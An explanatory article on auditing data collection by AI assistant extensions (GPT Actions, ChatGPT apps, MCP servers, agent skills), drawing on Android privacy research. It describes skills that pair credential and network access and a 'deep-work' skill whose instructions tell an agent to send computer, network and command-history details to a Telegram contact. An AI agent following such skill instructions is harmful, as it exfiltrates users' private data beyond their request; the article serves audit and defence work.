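An Android package has a version number and stays the same after release. An auditor can save it, cite the exact version in a report and analyse it again years later with a better tool.

In *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies*, Hashmi, Waheed and colleagues (2021) studied how data collection changed over time using old app packages. They used static and dynamic analysis on 5,240 releases of 268 popular apps from 2008 to 2016. They then searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, for copies of each privacy policy at three-month intervals, and paired each release with the first copy made after it.

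| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases compared with a policy | 187 | 1,748 |
| Releases with no undisclosed flows | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| Undisclosed flows per release | 1.28 | 2.98 |
| Undisclosed flows as a share of all flows | 29% | 46% |

The second row somewhat overstates the decline, because later releases had more data flows and so more chances to fail. But disclosure also got worse per flow, as shown in the last row, which is calculated from the published totals. The set of apps also changed, growing from 37 in 2011 to 225 in 2016. Comparing each release with the one before it avoids that problem. In 2016, 9.2% of releases had more undisclosed collection by the developer than their predecessors, and 2.5% had less.

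Some of these flows may never have left the phone. The static check looked for code that reads a type of data and for permission to run it, but not for a path to the network.

The policies were a weaker record than the software. Only 42.6% of the releases had a policy copy from within 12 months of the release date, and Hashmi and colleagues used the policy that was online in 2019 when the archive had none. Dates can matter in a legal case, and they cite Snapchat as an example. Its policy stated that the app did not access location between October 2012 and February 2013, while the app was sending location data to an analytics company. The FTC investigated and, in December 2014, ordered Snapchat to set up a privacy programme.

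Mobile app packages are also incomplete, because apps rely on servers that outsiders can't inspect and some download more code after installation. Hashmi and colleagues found that static analysis missed some flows of location data and advertising identifiers for this reason. Auditors can still examine much more of an app than of a hosted extension. The app's package contains most of the code that controls what data leaves the phone, whereas auditors of a hosted extension see little more than a schema.

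### Changes behind a stable name

If the job-search developer rebuilt the GPT's lost connection as a ChatGPT app, the app's MCP server would supply a list of tools with their schemas, and the developer could add a "date_of_birth" field to one of those schemas at any time. A platform could guard against this by using only the schemas it has reviewed. Even then, the developer could change the code behind them, for example to store messages that the server used to delete.

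Researchers can inspect the interface code of a ChatGPT app because it runs in the user's browser. Wang and colleagues examined this code for the apps listed in May 2026 and found that 75 of 888 used a function for sending messages to the model. A recipe app, for instance, can ask the model to suggest substitutes for an ingredient. Some apps construct these messages while running, often from text that their own servers return, so a reviewer who reads the code before publication can't predict what the messages will contain. The messages matter for privacy because they enter the context window. If the job-search app asked the model to find out Dana's preferred working hours, she might explain them by mentioning her back, and the model might include that in the next call.

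Two studies measured how often entries change in the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the entries and version histories of all 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses. In 40.6%, a description or destination had changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same.

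Most of those were rewritten descriptions, which need not affect data collection. The 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name matter more to an auditor. Kraishan assumes most were routine migrations, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users of the move, and the new host may belong to a different company.

The 51.1% also leaves out servers with a single version. If they are included, about 21% of all servers had a recorded change.

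Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every change affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

The measured share was only 11.9% because the same servers kept changing. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed often enough never changed. An audit of registry entries would therefore stay mostly accurate for a month. But an auditor couldn't keep it up to date by rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past, because that would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

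Neither study could observe changes to tool schemas, because the registry doesn't store the schemas. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. If the job board's server began asking for phone numbers in June, nobody could establish that in December unless someone had saved the earlier schema.

A tool's behaviour can change even when its server's version doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test of 18 MCP servers, each pinned to an exact version. After 24 hours, 4 of the 59 tools tested behaved differently. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers naturally vary, so this is weak evidence of a wider problem.

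### Extensions that disappear

In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 MCP servers on the public internet. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. The paper attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, such as previews, automated tests and programs on developers' laptops. Some may only have been offline during the second scan. Finished products probably last longer, so the figure is weak evidence about listed ChatGPT apps, but an auditor may be unable to test a server three days after finding it.

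A server can also seem to have disappeared because the auditor's software is out of date. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) explains that auditors need an additional type of probe to find servers that support only the newer form of the protocol.

Skills are files, so an auditor can archive them, but only while they are available. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues assembled 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. They found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer at the listed location, often because developers had reorganised their repositories, and that 188 repositories had become private. But they retrieved all 16,755 skills in the index of ClawHub, a marketplace that stores the skills itself.

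Custom GPTs were more stable. When Carrillo and colleagues rechecked their collection, 87% of the GPTs were still public. OpenAI is retiring the format, so most of them will soon be impossible to retest, and the saved manifests will be the main evidence.

### What an audit record needs

Because the schema, the server and the model can all change separately, a finding about an extension applies only to a particular combination of them. A record for the job-search app might look like this:

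```
checked:    5 December 2026, 14:02 UTC
endpoint:   api.jobs.example
protocol:   MCP version reported by the server
tool list:  saved in full, SHA-256 4be1...
policy:     saved in full, SHA-256 90c7...
model:      name and version shown by ChatGPT
account:    personal, paid, UK, memory off
```

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate a hash. If the developer changes one character of the schema, the hash changes, so a program can check thousands of extensions a day and alert the auditor only when a schema has changed. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the record also needs the full text.

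The auditor also has to prepare the text the same way each time before hashing it. Bharti once compared hashes without first removing spaces that another program had removed, and so wrongly classified 34 of 781 entries as out of date.

The hashes of the policy and schema help an auditor decide what to repeat. If only the policy changes, the auditor can compare the new text with the saved schema. If neither changes but ChatGPT's model does, the auditor needs to repeat any tests of what the model sends, but not the comparison of policy and schema. An auditor can't use hashes of public text to detect a change in what the job board does with the data it receives.

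### First and third parties

A schema contains the endpoint's address but not necessarily the name of the company behind it. Wu and colleagues compared registered domains, a method from web research. A registered domain is the part of an address that someone can buy, such as "jobs.example" in "api.jobs.example". They counted an Action as first-party if its registered domain matched that of the GPT containing it, and as third-party otherwise.

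By this test, 82.9% of the Actions in the May 2024 crawl were third-party, so most GPT builders had evidently connected someone else's service instead of building their own. Third-party Actions requested 6.03% more data items on average than first-party ones.

The 82.9% may be too high, because the GPT method would count a company that owns two domains as two parties. The method Hashmi and colleagues used for Android apps could instead miss third parties. They compared the names of software components, which usually contain a domain written backwards, and counted components with scrambled names as the developer's own.

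Most GPTs with Actions (90.9%) had only one. Of the rest, 55.3% connected to more than one domain, or about 5% of all GPTs with Actions. The Actions in these GPTs share a context window, so a reply from one service can influence what the model sends to another.

### Zapier and other intermediaries

Zapier connects online services to one another. Its Action appeared in 5.65% of the GPTs with Actions and was described as offering "thousands of actions via Zapier". Wu and colleagues found a similar but smaller arrangement at JustPaid, whose Action at the time supported only Stripe, a payment company, and accounting.

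Suppose the job-search GPT uses Zapier to save suitable jobs in a spreadsheet, along with Dana's email address and minimum salary. ChatGPT sends the data to Zapier, which forwards it to the spreadsheet service, where anyone with access to the file can read it. A schema audit records only Zapier as a recipient. An echo server in Zapier's place would show exactly what ChatGPT sends, but it would not forward the data to the spreadsheet service.

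Whether Dana knows who ends up with her data depends on who set up the connection. If she linked her own spreadsheet to Zapier, she chose the destination, but if the builder linked a recruitment agency's spreadsheet, she may never learn that the agency has her details.

### Advertising and analytics Actions

AdIntelli, an advertising service, had an Action in roughly 190 GPTs, or 3.5% of those with Actions. In a test conversation with AI Tool Hunt, a GPT that recommends AI products, Wu and colleagues saw the Action receive the GPT's name, its description and keywords about the conversation. Healthy Chef's advertising Action received more, the whole query, but a few keywords such as "redundancy" and "back pain" could still reveal a lot about Dana.

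Another Action, "Analytics to improve this assistant", appeared in 0.54% of the GPTs and collected search queries. It appeared with AdIntelli in three GPTs.

Wu and colleagues warn that a service present in many GPTs could follow a user from one to the next. A service such as AdIntelli would need some way to recognise the user. Advertisers on the web use cookies and IP addresses for this, but an Action's server receives the call from OpenAI's network, not from the user's browser. An email address or a sign-in would be enough, so the risk is real for GPTs that collect either, but no one has shown that AdIntelli tracked anyone this way.

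### Whose policy covers each step

Because OpenAI required policies only for individual Actions, no policy had to cover the builder's own decisions. In the spreadsheet example, responsibility could reasonably fall as follows:

| Step | Who should disclose it |
|---|---|
| The GPT uses Zapier | The builder, who chose it |
| Zapier keeps a copy of the request | Zapier |
| Zapier forwards the data to a spreadsheet | The builder, unless Dana connected her own account |
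| The spreadsheet service stores the data | The spreadsheet service |
| The recruitment agency reads the file | The builder and the agency |

Zapier can't usefully list every possible destination, but the builder knows which ones this GPT uses. A policy for the whole GPT could name them in a sentence or two.

Carrillo and colleagues describe a hypothetical calendar GPT whose builder tells it to send the user's location to an outside scheduling service, although that service's policy rules out collecting precise locations. An audit would label this an incorrect disclosure and attribute it to the scheduling service, even though the builder caused the mismatch and the service might not have asked for the location.

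Mobile developers often failed to name recipients too, even though auditors could see the first company to receive the data. Hashmi and colleagues searched each policy for the names of the third-party domains involved or the companies that owned them. In 82.2% of cases, at least one was missing, most often Facebook. Because the GDPR lets companies list categories of recipients instead of names, a missing name isn't necessarily a violation, but it prevents users from following their data to the recipient's privacy policy.

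### Inferring sharing from advertisers' bids

When researchers can't see data moving between servers, they can sometimes detect its effects. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues did this for voice skills, the add-ons to Amazon's Alexa assistant, in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022). They first recorded the speakers' network traffic, which was encrypted. Of 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and only two contacted their own developers' domains, because Amazon passes users' requests on to the skills, much as OpenAI does for Actions.

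They then looked at advertising. Many websites auction their advertising space through the visitor's browser, where a researcher can read the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about. The experiment had four stages:

1. The team created ten Amazon accounts, each with its own speaker and IP address. Nine represented people with a particular interest, such as fashion or pets, and one was a control.
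2. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category for each of the nine accounts, then visited up to 200 websites, six times in all, to record bids.
3. They had a computer voice speak commands to the skills.
4. They visited the websites another 25 times, using browsers logged in to the same Amazon accounts.

Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids. Using them did.

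| Account | Median bid per thousand views | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.156 | 0.030 |
| Religion | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| Navigation | 0.099 | 0.015 |
| Fashion | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.225 |
| Wine | 0.065 | 0.225 |
| Health | 0.057 | 0.225 |
| Control | 0.030 | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the skills had no effect, adjusted here for nine comparisons. Six accounts had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. For the pets account, the reported effect size of 0.428 means that a randomly chosen bid for that account would be higher than one for the control about 71% of the time, ignoring ties.

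The study's abstract highlights bids up to 30 times higher than the control's average. The 30-times figure came from the health account, whose bids were not significantly higher overall. The six significant results are therefore better evidence.

Using one account per interest is a weakness because the control account may have attracted unusually low bids by chance. Visiting websites 25 times reduces the noise within an account but doesn't address this problem. Bids were similar before the skills were in use, which makes a chance difference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

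The experiment also can't establish who shared the data. Amazon had all of it and runs an advertising business. Data the researchers requested from Amazon showed that the company had inferred that the fashion account's user was interested in fashion. Another 41 companies had matched their cookies with Amazon's, which lets companies recognise the same browser. By contrast, none of the 79 adverts from companies whose skills the team had installed appeared only to the relevant account. The results are good evidence that Alexa use affected advertising, but weak evidence that skill developers passed on the data they received.

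### Adapting the experiment to assistants

The same design would be harder to use for the job-search app. Alexa and the test browser shared an Amazon account, but the job board receives a call from OpenAI with no cookie from Dana's browser. Advertisers could connect her app use to her browsing only through something like her email address. Jazlan and colleagues found that some chatbots already send hashed email addresses to outside companies, so this is plausible. To test for it, the test accounts would need to use the same address in the app and on ordinary shopping sites.

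Chatbots' own trackers could also raise the bids. Most of the chatbots in that study shared information with third parties, and *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) reports that an AI browser assistant sent users' raw queries to Google Analytics. An auditor could separate these effects with four groups of accounts:

| Group | Conversation about finding work | Destination of the tool call |
|---|---|---|
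| A | No | None |
| B | Yes | None |
| C | Yes | Auditor's echo server |
| D | Yes | Job board |

A difference between A and B would point to the chatbot or its trackers. Groups C and D both use an extension, so a difference between them would point to the job board. Writing *D* and *C* for each group's average bid, the estimated effect of the job board is

(*D*after − *D*before) − (*C*after − *C*before).

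Each group would need many accounts, because bids vary widely and one unusual account could distort the result. Finding no difference would still prove little, because the job board might share data with recruiters or lenders who don't bid for web adverts. The bids also wouldn't reveal advertising inside the chatbot, since *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) points out that a platform can profile users from their prompts without outside trackers.

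Planting email addresses takes less work when the auditor is testing a single extension. The auditor gives one address only to the job-search app and mentions another only in ordinary chats. If a lender writes to the first address and nobody writes to the second, the app's operator probably shared or leaked the address.

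## What replaces permissions when the data source is a conversation

An auditor of a phone app can rule out some data flows before running the app. An Android app can't read the phone's contacts or precise location unless its developer has requested the matching permission and the user has granted it. An auditor of the job-search GPT has no list of permissions to start from, because Dana's personal details come from what she writes.

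### What Android permissions do for an audit

An Android app's manifest lists the permissions the app may need. If the list doesn't include contacts, the app can't read them, so the auditor can rule out that data flow. Permissions also help auditors choose sources for static analysis. A system call that requires a permission is an obvious candidate because Android's designers have already decided that the data behind it needs protection.

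An auditor learns less from a permission listed in the manifest than from one that is missing, because developers often request more permissions than their apps need. *Stowaway*, an early analysis tool, measured this habit in Android apps. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the same habit in browser extensions and Alexa skills. The manifest therefore sets an upper limit on the protected data an app can read, but the app may read or send much less.

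Permissions never covered text that users type. This mattered less on a phone, because a form gives users some of the information a permission request would. Someone who types a salary into a job app can see whose app it is and which field they are filling in. When they type it into ChatGPT instead, a model selects which company receives it.

### Health, salary and other people in one message

Suppose Dana adds, "No lifting, because of my back. My sister Ruth can drive me on Tuesdays unless her MS is bad." Together with her first message, the chat now contains Dana's salary, her medical history, and the name and illness of her sister, who may never have used ChatGPT, all as ordinary text. Android has separate permissions for the contacts list and the heart-rate sensor, but none of the app permission settings that OpenAI lists would let Dana share her salary while withholding her medical history.

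According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app can receive the device's precise location only if the user turns on a location-sharing feature. Like an Android permission, the feature controls data that comes from the device through a known channel. But if a user types "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" into the conversation, the model can send the app an equally precise location even when the feature is off.

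OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation for developers lets an app collect data that local law treats as sensitive only if the tool strictly needs it, the user has given adequate consent, and the developer has prominently disclosed the collection beforehand. Developers can follow this rule when they design a schema. But if the model includes Dana's operation in a free-text field anyway, the job board's server receives the information before anyone there can decline it.

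### OAuth scopes, prompts, notices and annotations

ChatGPT apps have several controls that resemble permissions. One test is whether they would keep information about Dana's operation from reaching the job board.

| Control | What it limits | Who enforces it | Would it keep the operation from the job board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | What ChatGPT can do in Dana's job-board account | The developer's server | No |
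| Confirmation prompt | Whether a particular call goes out | ChatGPT | Only if Dana refuses the call |
| Notice before connecting | Nothing after Dana accepts | Nobody | Only if she doesn't connect the app |
| Tool annotation | How ChatGPT presents a call | OpenAI, when it reviews the app | No |
| Memory setting | The use of details from past chats | ChatGPT | Only if she mentioned it in a different chat |

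OAuth scopes look most like Android permissions. They have fixed names, such as "files:read", and the user agrees to them on a consent screen. But they protect data moving from the service to ChatGPT, rather than from the user to the service. If Dana links her job-board account, a scope might let ChatGPT read her saved applications without letting it submit new ones. The job board already has those applications, and the scope doesn't limit what ChatGPT sends it in a search. OpenAI also leaves enforcement to developers, whose servers must check the scopes on every call. Some tools need no login and so have no scopes.

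A confirmation prompt can stop data from leaving, because the call waits for the user's answer. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions and, for some apps, allow all actions. OpenAI says these settings affect when ChatGPT asks for confirmation, but not what the app can access.

The settings sort actions by what they do in the connected service, not by the data in the request. A job search is presumably a read action, so allowing read actions would work much like "Always allow" did for Actions. Dana's messages could then go out without a permission prompt.

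The notice comes too early to be specific. ChatGPT shows Dana the app's terms and privacy policy before she enables the app, when she hasn't yet mentioned her operation. So OpenAI can warn her only that the app may receive relevant parts of her conversations and, if Memory is on, relevant memories.

An app can receive data other than location without listing it in a tool schema. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a call can carry an anonymised identifier for the user and another for the conversation.

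The user identifier may matter most, because it could let the job board recognise Dana in a later chat without a login. Carrillo and colleagues found no such identifier in the Action calls they examined. An auditor could now connect two echo servers to one account and check whether both receive the same identifier. If they did, two developers could combine their records about Dana.

Tool annotations are labels that an MCP server attaches to its tools. "readOnlyHint" marks a tool that changes nothing, "destructiveHint" one that may delete or overwrite data, "idempotentHint" one that is safe to call twice with the same values, and "openWorldHint" one that deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that all four are hints. A tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files, so clients must distrust annotations from servers they don't otherwise trust.

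OpenAI requires three of the four labels and often rejects apps that get them wrong. But once an app is in use, the labels affect only how ChatGPT presents a call to the user.

None of the labels describes personal data, and "readOnlyHint" is easy to misread. OpenAI tells developers not to use it for a tool that can write logs. Taken literally, the job board can't label its search tool read-only if it logs searches. Few developers are likely to apply the rule so strictly, and an outsider can't check whether the server keeps logs. OpenAI's reviewers also accept "false" for "openWorldHint" if a tool works entirely within private systems. A job board that stored Dana's medical details in a private database could truthfully answer "false".

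In March 2026, five proposals for new MCP tool annotations were open, including labels for secrets and sensitive data. Such labels would help only if the assistant acted on them. At that time, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed them the annotations in approval prompts.

### Tools that share a context window

Android gives each app its own user ID and controls communication between apps. Wang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT has no such separation. The descriptions, calls and results of all the tools in a chat share one context window. A developer's server can't read that window directly, but the model can copy anything in it into a call to any of the tools.

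In the May 2024 crawl, Wu and colleagues counted how many Actions shared a GPT:

| Actions in the GPT | Share of GPTs with Actions |
|---|---|
| One | 90.9% |
| Two | 6.6% |
| Three | 1.2% |
| Four to ten | 1.3% |

About 500 GPTs therefore had more than one Action. Some Actions appeared alongside many others. For example, the web-browsing service webPilot appeared with 63 other Actions across various GPTs.

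In the recipe GPT Healthy Chef, Actions from the recipe service Spoonacular and the advertising service Adzedek shared a context. When the user asked one question about food, the model filled in both services' schemas, and Adzedek's Action received the user's full query.

Android permissions would not have prevented this either, because an advertising component inside a phone app normally shares the app's permissions. But on a phone, a programmer has to write code that passes the user's text to the advertising component, whereas in Healthy Chef a field in Adzedek's schema was enough to pass it.

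ChatGPT apps stay available in every chat once connected, so the user's choices determine which tools are available in the same conversation. Suppose Dana connects her calendar as well as the job board. The calendar returns "physiotherapy, Tuesday 10:00", and the model sends the job board a message saying that she can't work on Tuesday mornings because of physiotherapy. An auditor who tested only the job board would not see this flow.

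The Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise treat risk as a property of the whole session, because a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They discuss a remedy similar to taint analysis, in which the client marks the session as tainted once a tool has brought in risky material, then asks for approval more often. A client could also block tools that contact outsiders after another tool has read private data. Tracking risk by session is much coarser than following a single value through a program. Once a tool has read Dana's calendar, the client might interrupt every job search, even those that contain nothing from the calendar.

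### Isolation and its cost

Wu and colleagues suggest isolating Actions from one another, and Wang and colleagues describe how isolation could work for ChatGPT apps:

1. The main model keeps the conversation with the user. Each app gets a separate context of its own.
2. When the user needs an app, the main model summarises the relevant part of the conversation and passes on only the summary.
3. The app's prompts and results stay in its own context. The app can't write to the main conversation or to another app's context.
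4. The main model inspects the app's answer before adding it to the conversation.

In Dana's case, the job board would receive data from her calendar only if the main model put it in the summary. An auditor inside the platform would also have one obvious place to look for unnecessary data.

The weak point is that a model has to enforce the boundary. Messages between Android apps have defined fields, so the operating system can check them against fixed rules. A summary is free text, so checking whether it contains too much requires another language model, which can make mistakes. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for the answers apps return, but it applies equally to the summaries sent to them. A model that includes Dana's operation in a tool call might also include it in a summary.

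Isolation also makes it harder for apps to work together. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user finds a flight with one app and then asks ChatGPT to add the departure to another app's calendar. This is easy when the apps share a context. With isolation, the main model would have to get the departure time from one app and pass it to the other, and it could lose a detail at either step.

Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off exists but don't measure it. Gupta and colleagues tested filters that let through about 20 percentage points fewer of the necessary facts, which gives a rough idea of how much useful information isolation might lose.

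### What skills declare

A skill uses whatever access the agent already has, so an accurate list of what it needs would be especially useful. The format has a field that looks like such a list:

```
name: find-part-time-work
description: Finds part-time jobs near the user
allowed-tools: Read
```

In a skill's header, "allowed-tools" lists the tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. Despite its name, it doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, a skill with this header could still run commands or contact a server, though the agent would keep its usual prompts for those actions.

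Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files and inferred its capabilities, such as reading files, running commands or sending data over the network. The team compared these capabilities with the tools that skills declared, but only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 listings with readable headers declared any.

| Declaration compared with the skill's files | Listings | Share |
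|---|---|---|
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated in one respect and overstated in another | 157 | 20% |
| Matching | 166 | 22% |

457 declarations (59%) left out something the skill could do. Phone app developers typically do the opposite and request too much.

The reversal makes sense because omissions have different consequences in the two kinds of declaration. If an Android developer leaves out a permission the app needs, the feature breaks, and the developer notices and adds it. An unnecessary permission breaks nothing and can stay in the manifest for years, so most of the errors that remain are excessive requests. If a skill's author leaves out a tool, the skill still works and the user may just see an extra prompt, so the author has little reason to correct the list.

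For the same reason, "understated" is a harsh word for some of these declarations. An author who wants the agent to ask before running any command should leave commands off the list. The 304 overstated declarations may deserve more concern, because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't appear to need. An understated list misleads mainly those who take it for a full description of the skill. The format doesn't require a full description, and it has no term for access to passwords and other credentials.

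The 59% also combines very different rates from the two marketplaces. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations were understated, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, the company where most of the researchers work, and no outside party has evaluated it. A different model might infer different capabilities, as happened when researchers changed the model behind SkillPrivus.

### Capability and collection

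A skill's capabilities are weak evidence of what its developer collects. Pandey and colleagues inferred that half of the listings could run commands, but they observed commands in only about 8% of listings when an agent ran each skill in an isolated test environment. They can't confidently attribute even those commands to the skills, because the agent also ran commands in every one of a smaller set of comparison runs without the skill.

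The same gap appears for data leaving the computer. The team found 397 listings that combined access to credentials with access to the network, which could let them steal passwords. In the test runs, only three skills produced outbound activity that the team classed as an attempt to take data out. A second model flagged 1,066 listings for moving sensitive data across a "trust boundary", but this category is much broader, and a flag doesn't mean that a developer received anything.

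Three is probably an undercount, because most skills ran only once and one session exercises few of a skill's functions. None of the larger figures measures the rate of data collection, though. To show collection, an auditor has to identify the data, where it was sent and who controls that destination.

### Comparing each action with the request

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, a different team from the one behind the GPT audit, replace the fixed permission with the user's current request. Their tool, also called SkillScope, treats an action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task works just as well without it. For an action *a* and a prompt *p*,

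over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*).

The same action can therefore pass for one request and fail for another. A skill that analyses a software project may send its report to a colleague's server if the user asked for that, but not if the user asked only for a local summary. SkillPrivus, by contrast, judges a skill against its stated purpose, which is the same for every user.

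SkillScope maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of connected actions, and marks as suspicious any that don't fit the skill's description. It then generates user requests that would lead to each suspicious action. For each request, it checks whether the user authorised the action, and reruns the skill without the action to see whether the task still succeeds.

One real skill, "deep-work", offers to record periods of concentrated work on the user's computer and chart them. Showing the last seven days requires only the local records. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect and send out details of the computer, its network settings and the user's command history.

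The team collected 110,046 skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable files. SkillScope marked 8,328 of these as suspicious and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of the skills kept.

That share may be too high, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most skills are harmless. The researchers tested SkillScope on 100 over-privileged and 100 benign skills and report an F1 score of 94.53%. With one label per skill, only one result fits that score: the tool found 95 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the benign ones. Applying those error rates to the whole collection, with the correction used earlier for the GPT audits, gives

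*p* = (0.096 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.94 − 1) ≈ 0.04.

On this estimate, about 4% of the skills were over-privileged, and more than half of the 6,590 were false alarms. But six errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the tool wrongly flags 3% of benign skills instead of 6%, about 7% of the skills were over-privileged.

An over-privileged action may also collect no data for the developer, as when it runs an unnecessary command or makes a lasting change to the user's files. The "deep-work" skill is a stronger case of data collection because its instructions name an outside recipient, but an auditor would still have to establish who controls the Telegram account.

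SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an over-privileged action runs only when the request calls for it. In the team's tests, this reduced such actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still succeeded. Rewriting is closer to an enforced permission than anything in the skill format, but it requires access to the skill's files, so it wouldn't work on a hosted service such as the job board.

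An auditor could still borrow the removal test. If the job board's server accepts outside clients, the auditor can send it the same search with and without Dana's operation in "original_text". If the server returns the same jobs both times, the search probably didn't need the medical detail. Removing "part-time" should change the results, which would confirm that the server uses the field.
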